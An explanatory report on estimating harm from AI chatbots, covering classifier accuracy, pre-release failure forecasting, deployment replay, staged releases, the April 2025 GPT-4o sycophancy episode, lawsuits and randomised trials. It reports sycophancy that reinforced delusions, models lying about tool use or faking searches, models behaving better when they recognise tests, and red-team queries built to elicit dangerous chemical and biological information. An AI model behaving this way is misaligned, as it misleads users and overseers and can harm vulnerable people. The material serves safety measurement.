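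Testing the classifier precisely enough requires many examples. Among 10,000 users known not to be in the situation, a specificity of 99.9% would produce about 10 false alarms and one of 99.85% about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 such users, the counts would be about 100 and 150, which are easy to tell apart. But confirming that many users' situations would require people to read their private histories, which few companies will have them do.

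It takes much less work to have trained reviewers read some of the flagged conversations. If they check 300 of the 1,500 flagged users and confirm 100, the developer can estimate that about 500 of the flagged users are true cases, without knowing the specificity. Dividing by a sensitivity of 80% gives a total of about 625, the same answer as before. The reviewers would have to read sensitive conversations, but there is precedent for this on a small scale. Chatterji and colleagues mention an earlier Anthropic study whose checks covered 100 flagged conversations and 100 random ones.

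The missed cases are harder to find. In the example, about one in 8,000 unflagged users is a missed case, so reviewers would have to read thousands of histories to find one. A second, more easily triggered classifier could narrow the search. Even if the true sensitivity were only 20%, the estimate would be a quarter of the true figure, which is still within a factor of ten.

False alarms also build up over time. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, a user with 50 harmless conversations a month has a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag, more than three times the flag rate in the example. Heavy users will therefore seem more at risk than they are, unless the developer tests the classifier on whole user histories instead of single conversations.

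Changes in prevalence are easier to measure than its level. If the classifier and the mix of conversations stay the same, the false-alarm rate stays almost constant, and a rise in the flag rate from 0.15% to 0.23% implies that prevalence rose by about 0.1 percentage points. A developer could use this to detect a product change that raised prevalence, even if the developer were unsure of the starting level.

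### What developers cannot see

Much of a model's use takes place inside other companies' products. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session, and it can't see whether a customer's employee reviews the result. It also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders goes through, or whether an apparent data theft is a security test. Many of the riskiest clusters were probably tests, so the records can overstate danger as well as understate it.

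Records from one product can also miss use that moves to another. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have switched to the API and to coding agents. Someone who looked only at ChatGPT records might conclude that exposure to faulty code was shrinking while it was growing elsewhere. For private copies of open-weight models, download counts are a poor substitute for records of use, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

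Averages don't show whether a few people account for much of the use. At 26 messages a week, a topic with 1.9% of messages accounts for about one message per user every two weeks. That could mean that everyone raises it now and then, or that one user in 50 talks about nothing else. Dependence on a chatbot is a plausible danger only in the second case. Chatterji and colleagues drew a separate sample with up to six messages from each user, which keeps heavy users from dominating it, but an analyst needs each person's full history to find the people most at risk. Typical figures can also obscure long runs by agents. The median turn in Claude Code, meaning a stretch of work before the agent stops, lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

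The largest gap in usage records is what users do after the conversation ends. A developer can get an exposure rate by counting questions about medicines and a failure rate by checking a sample of the answers, but its logs seldom show who went on to take the medicine. Estimating harm requires other evidence, such as hospital records or follow-up interviews, so a limit on injuries is much harder to enforce than a limit on dangerous answers.

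### What outsiders can check

Surveys can cover users of any model, including copies that no developer can track, and can include questions about what happened afterwards. The answers depend on respondents' memory and honesty, and Chatterji and colleagues cite reasons to expect bias in them. A survey of a few thousand people is also too small to measure the rarest hazards reliably. At a prevalence of 0.06%, a sample of 5,000 would contain about three cases.

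Researchers can read the actual text of conversations that users agree to share. For their ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, as the human-labelled test. They also published their labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so anyone can check them. But the people who share their chats are not typical. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, while another public set, LMSYS-1M-Chat, had more conversations that tested the models' limits.

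Public posts are an even weaker guide to how people use AI. Chatterji and colleagues cite an analysis of forums and articles that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but they found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. They attribute the difference to the analysis's unrepresentative sources. People may be more likely to write about an emotional conversation than about a corrected email.

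Direct access to company data would resolve more questions about exposure, and the Digital Services Act will require some access for ChatGPT's search function. The ChatGPT study's comparison of use across occupations suggests how wider access could work. The researchers sent approved calculations to a secure system that held the employment data and received only totals for groups of at least 100 users. An outside auditor could similarly run a classifier inside a developer's system and receive only the counts. The auditor could also add conversations whose correct classification is known, to measure how often the classifier misses a hazard or raises a false alarm.

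## Forecasting rare failures before release

A model has no usage records before its release. To set its tier on launch day, a regulator could use the exposure rate of the model it replaces, but would have to find the failure rate by testing. This is feasible for common failures, but the number of tests needed quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would probably have produced a failure. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, for large n,

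p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A model that passes all 10,000 of its tests could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day could have 300,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
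| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Butler and Finelli described this limit in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testing a single copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

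Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% after its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect from a system after n uses without a failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the next m uses are also free of failures is n / (n + m). The system therefore has a 50% chance of completing another n uses without a failure. After ten million clean tests, the chance of getting through one day of a billion messages without a failure is about 1%. An observer who already had strong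 reasons to trust the system would be more optimistic, but mainly because of those reasons rather than the tests.

The limit is much less severe for the risk to one person. At 26 messages a week, the ChatGPT average in July 2025, someone would send about 68,000 messages in fifty years. About 200,000 tests without a failure would show that such a user should expect less than one failure in that time. Developers can run that many tests, so they can often show that a model is safe for each user even when they cannot show that total failures will be few.

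Computing power has also become far cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that very long simulated tests had become feasible, but that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the results. If a grading model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, three billion tests will produce 300,000 false alarms for people to check. A grader that cannot detect some type of failure is worse, because no number of tests will reveal that failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC highly recommends in IEC 61508 that SIL 4 software undergo probabilistic testing, but accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

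### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close it came to a failure. A language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a bad output. The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a large deployment.

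1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the expected queries.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by generating many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where "share" is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
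5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the largest value approaches one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight for high enough scores. They chose it by analogy with how language models improve in training, so the assumption needs checking against data.

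In the extrapolation, each tenfold rise in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same fraction. In this invented example the fraction is two-thirds, so the exponent in the second column falls from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 10^−2.7, or 0.2% | Forecast |
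| 100,000 | About 10^−1.8, or 1.7% | Forecast |

A tester who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 queries, the worst has a 1.7% chance of producing a failure, and many others are nearly as likely to produce one. If pᵢ is the chance that query i produces a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or about 10%.

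For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten chemical and nine biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each, designed to elicit dangerous information. The researchers made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the chance of any bad output, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

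Forecasts of the worst query among 90,000 in deployment, made from 900 test queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

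Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of the instructions, instead of one exact sentence. The average error was about 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, although the largest simulated deployment had only 10,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions to an assistant, such as a request to act as a health adviser. They forecast how likely the worst of these was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are the questions where no instruction in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than not.

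The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion messages a day would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they have not tested it at that scale. In one set of experiments, the forecasts became more exaggerated the further they reached. Small probabilities also take many samples to measure. If 500 answers to one query are all harmless, the elicitation probability could still be as high as 0.6% under the 3/n bound.

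### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a popular product can test a new model on real queries instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with old ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI picks users' messages at random, keeps each conversation up to that point, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

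OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of four of the actual rate, which comfortably meets the factor-of-ten standard for a limit on estimated harm. The table lists six of the 20 forecasts, as bad replies per 100,000.

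| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecasting error, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The errors for emotional reliance and delusional beliefs were smaller but are more worrying for users, because both rates were forecast to fall slightly and instead rose. In a billion daily replies, the difference between 10.6 and 32.1 per 100,000 is 215,000 replies.

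Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor takes much less work than the replay and was about as accurate overall. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average by the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. The team had also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, though before looking at the outcomes, so the comparison is a fair test of the method but not purely a pre-release prediction.

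Of the 13 larger changes in disallowed content over three releases, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 12, against 7 for prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models failed on them. Models also find the replay harder to recognise as a test, which matters because a clean result proves little if a model behaves better when it notices it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

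OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. Replay can therefore give a regulator a launch-day estimate for common misbehaviour, but not for the rare catastrophes that capability thresholds address.

Outsiders can do something similar with the public conversations in WildChat. Using 100,000 of them, Williams and colleagues made predictions that were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. OpenAI reports that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A regulator could therefore roughly check a company's forecasts without access to its logs, at least for chat.

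Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents act on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a model tried to identify the real session, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources. The sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, so they are weak evidence of how customers use agents.

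### Why past queries may mislead

All these methods assume that future queries resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same concern about ordinary software, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, changes in what people asked were a minor problem. Most of the large errors came from differences between OpenAI's simulation and the live product, and without those differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. But GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

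Ordinary users adapt to such jumps. If a new model is much better at reading medical scans, people will send it more scans, and the old logs will understate that exposure. A developer can partly correct for this by giving more weight to recent conversations and by manually raising the exposure estimate for features it is adding.

The tests must also be independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the upper bound would then be 3% instead of 0.03%. Estimates for a model combined with its safeguard can also wrongly assume independence. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, and a second model that screens its answers misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates to get one in a million is valid only if the queries that confuse one model are no more likely to confuse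 the other. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them.

Failures can also cluster in deployment, when thousands of people ask about the same news event on the same day. Clustering doesn't necessarily change the long-run average, so it matters less for a yearly limit on harm than for a claim that no failure will occur this week.

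Deliberate misuse creates a forecasting problem that better sampling cannot fix, because the number of attempts depends on the safeguard. In a process plant, an engineer can estimate separately how often a safeguard will be needed and how likely it is to fail, because a weak valve does not make the pressure rise more often. A person who gets a refusal, however, can reword the request and try again, and someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and post it online. If a developer makes a safeguard ten times more reliable and attackers respond with ten times as many attempts, the number of successes stays the same. A strong safeguard may also make casual attackers give up, which would reduce the number of attempts.

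Logs from older models are a poor guide to how often people will ask a stronger model for dangerous help. Few people will keep asking a model for a weapon design it is too weak to produce, but more may ask when a stronger model appears. Jones and colleagues did not simulate this kind of adaptation, and they name adaptive attackers as a subject for further work. Their artificial attackers wrote each query without learning from earlier refusals.

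Testers can instead search for the most dangerous query by having software refine a prompt step by step until the model fails. This avoids guessing how often people will attack. However, Jones and colleagues point out that the search may find failures too rare to arise in practice, or miss real ones because it tried the wrong prompts. The search also measures what a determined person could get from a model, which is close to what capability thresholds already measure. Forecasts based on past use are therefore better suited to accidents than to misuse.

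### What a staged release adds

A developer can replace some of this guesswork with evidence by releasing a model to a few people first. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems might face less stringent requirements when first put into use, with the decision made openly as one about acceptable risk. For example, the developer of a service with a billion messages a day could send a small share of them to a new model and increase that share each week.

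| Share of messages | Messages in the week | If no failure occurs, upper bound on failures a day at full release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 million | About 430 |
| 1% | 70 million | About 43 |
| 10% | 700 million | About 4 |

Each week without a failure lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but it does not mean the next stage will be free of failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information should give only a 9% chance that a stage ten times larger than all previous failure-free use will also pass without a failure.

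The main benefit of a staged release is that fewer people encounter a failure before the developer finds it. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 100 times on the first day of a full release. In the staged release, the failure would probably first appear within two weeks, and the developer could pause after one or two cases. This works only for failures that somebody notices, and only if society can tolerate the first few. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, a staged release is not an acceptable way to discover the failure rate.

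Developers can learn more from each stage by tracking near misses. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries, which would show how close the model was coming to a failure and how much longer it could run at low risk. Live queries would also show whether demand was changing. A developer can keep comparing forecasts with outcomes and add a safety margin based on past errors. For example, if its forecasts have sometimes been 20 times too low, a regulator could require the next one to be at least 20 times below the limit.

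The failures found in a release stage depend on who takes part. A release to vetted testers excludes most misusers, so a clean result is almost no evidence about misuse. A random sample of customers is more representative, but a misuser may keep opening accounts until one is selected. Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a short stage. If a person comes to depend on a chatbot over six months, they will not stand out in the first week's data, and the developer would have to follow the same users over time to notice.

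## Harm to users of models below the thresholds

Slow harms can also go unnoticed in a staged release because users like the behaviour that may lead to them. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was a sub-threshold model, meaning its developer judged it to be below every capability threshold. In its Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings because they had played no practical part in running the framework.

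Nine days later OpenAI began to release the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and rash decisions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

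The sycophancy came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

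The trial on real users measured their approval, which can be a misleading guide to harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The capability thresholds gave OpenAI no reason to examine the update more closely. The Preparedness Framework covers an incremental update if the update might reach a threshold, for example through an unexpectedly large gain in ability, but this one mainly changed the model's manner. A change in behaviour can therefore reach hundreds of millions of people within two days without affecting a model's tier. OpenAI gave no count of people harmed by the update, so the episode is evidence of a gap in testing rather than of injuries.

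### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Most of the public evidence of injury comes from lawsuits, and it consists almost entirely of allegations. The suits concern GPT-4o and ChatGPT in general, not only the few days the April update was live.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Another suit concerns the death of Austin Gordon,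 a 40-year-old from Colorado. OpenAI called his death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported three more lawsuits in October 2026. Two plaintiffs allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 at the age of 15. His family says that investigators found no history of mental illness and named long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) attributes this account to the family, not to the police, whose confirmation would bring it close to an official finding on cause.

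Two court rulings in these cases addressed how the suits should proceed, without determining whether ChatGPT caused a death. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a product or a service, whether free-speech law protects its output, and how the law on defective design applies to a language model. In April a federal judge allowed the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue its suit alongside a separate one in a state court. The judge was deciding whether the two suits overlapped too much, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

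Verdicts for the plaintiffs could establish that a model contributed to some deaths, which would set a minimum for the total. They would not give a rate of harm, because a court decides what happened to one person, and the number of cases depends on how many families find a troubling chat log, hire a lawyer and sue.

### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of each of three kinds of trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

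| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap. The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates that may change materially. It accepts some false alarms to catch enough true cases, but gives no error rates for its classifier. As in the earlier example of a 0.15% flag rate, a small change in the false-alarm rate could account for most or all of such a figure.

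If the shares have not changed, the 1.2 billion weekly users of November 2026 would include 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's later replay study does not update the shares, because it counts bad replies instead of people with these signs.

None of these figures measures harm caused by the model. People had suicidal thoughts and delusions long before chatbots, so an analyst needs a base rate, the share of similar people who would be in the same state without ChatGPT. The comparison group must match users in age and country, and its figures must cover the same length of time. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people each week. Comparing the weekly share with a survey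 about the past year could therefore make ChatGPT's users look much better or much worse off than everyone else, depending on how much the group changes from week to week, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

Base rates also matter for the lawsuits. Suppose that, without chatbots, 100 per million users would die by suicide each year, a round figure in the range of ordinary national rates. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 120,000 deaths. If a tenth of those people had mentioned their plans to ChatGPT, 12,000 families a year could find such a conversation even if the model had never affected anyone's decision. A log in which the model encourages a death is stronger evidence because it shows a failure by the model, but it does not show what the person would have done without that encouragement.

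### Distorted beliefs and regretted actions

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by looking at how the model replied and what users did next. They used Clio, the privacy-preserving system described earlier, to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values.

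A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the potential to distort beliefs could be severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. If the potential was at least moderate, the larger model also checked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

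| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user took an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues found no signs that distorted value judgements had taken effect. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (0.076%) with severe potential to distort beliefs. The similarity to OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania is a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure is a share of users rather than conversations.

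The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Total use is therefore a poor guide to this hazard, because a companion app could add more to it than a much larger coding assistant would by doubling its traffic.

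Users introduced the distorted beliefs far more often than Claude did. They brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves and asked for confirmation, and Claude agreed emphatically. In some conversations, users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. They may have held the beliefs already, and some would have acted on them without Claude.

Sharma and colleagues think that their figures for distortions that took effect are probably too low, because people often regret something later without telling the chatbot. The classifier's errors could instead make the figures too high. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as close agreement. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential in user-submitted feedback appeared to rise between late 2024 and late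 2025. The kind of people who send feedback may have changed over that year, so the rise does not show that newer models are worse.

### Trials of chatbot use

A randomised trial can separate a chatbot's effects from the troubles that people bring to it, but only for the factors it randomises. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, run for MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people had to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The trial randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

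On average, participants in the trial became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised less. All of them used a chatbot, so the changes may have come from something else, such as holidays or the season.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more for that reason. The comparison between voice and text is better evidence because participants were assigned to them at random. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But voice users also talked for longer, so comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm from the extra time.

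Other trials randomised the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues found that using an AI that sought a relationship with users for a month had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health, compared with using an AI that avoided relationships. For emotional health, the confidence interval excluded average effects larger than a twentieth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested flattery over several weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Their participants consistently felt good in the moment but did not become more connected to the people in their lives.

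The best evidence on the effects of using AI at all comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the trial, the gap was 0.16. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

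Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. If that explains the result, a chatbot can make people lonelier even if it answers every question correctly, and no test of its answers would reveal the harm.

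The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although an analysis correcting for this difference gave similar results. The trial also included only people who had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those most attached to it. Heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users, which is some reason to doubt that heavy use itself explains the loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial.

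An average effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small for one person but can matter across a population. Suppose loneliness follows a normal distribution and everyone more than two standard deviations above the mean counts as severely lonely, which is 2.3% of people. If AI use raises everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, the share rises to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more people in every million. Nobody knows whether the effect is the same for everyone or holds outside this group of volunteers.

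Other trials found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. In another trial, daily messages with a companion helped less than daily messages with a human peer. Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without it. These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings, since a conversation can provide immediate comfort while the habit of asking a chatbot gradually replaces contact with people.

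### Separating harm caused from harm prevented

For any one user, there are four possible combinations of what happens with a chatbot and what would have happened without it.

| | Would have survived without a chatbot | Would have died without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with a chatbot | No effect | Harm prevented |
| Dies with a chatbot | Harm caused | No effect |

Nobody can observe what happens to the same person both with and without a model. A trial that compares users with non-users therefore measures only the difference between the harm the model causes and the harm it prevents. If a model caused 2,000 deaths and prevented 3,000, the trial would show 1,000 fewer deaths among users, and the model would look safe. Its developer could still save up to 2,000 more people by fixing the replies that led to the deaths.

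A regulator deciding on safeguards would therefore learn more from a trial that compares two versions of the same model. A developer could give a new safeguard to a random half of users before giving it to everyone, and follow both groups through surveys, hospital records and death records. Developers already run randomized comparisons to see which version people prefer. It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard that is known to work, but most new safeguards are unproven.

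Deaths are so rare, however, that even a very large trial might miss a serious problem. If a model caused a hypothetical 2,000 deaths a year among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the annual rate would be 1.7 deaths per million users. The total would still meet the number in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two death rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

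n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Assuming a background rate of 100 suicides per million, a trial would have to follow about 570 million people in each group for a year to detect a rise to 101.7 per million. It would have to enrol nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, we would expect about 0.0001 extra deaths, so trials like Fang and colleagues' cannot show whether such a problem exists.

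The extra deaths would be easier to detect if they were concentrated in one group. If all 2,000 occurred among 1.8 million high-risk users with a background rate of 5,000 deaths per million, the rate would rise to about 6,100 per million, and a trial would need about 71,000 people in each group. Only the developer could find that many high-risk users, and it would have to handle very sensitive records to follow them. Suicide attempts and hospital visits are more common than deaths, so a trial that counted them could be smaller.

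The April 2025 update was a kind of natural experiment, but a poor one for detecting extra deaths. At the same background rate, about 550 of 500 million users would die by suicide in any four days. Random variation would hide an increase of less than about 12%, even if someone matched every account to a death record. Any effect that took weeks to develop would fall outside the four-day window.

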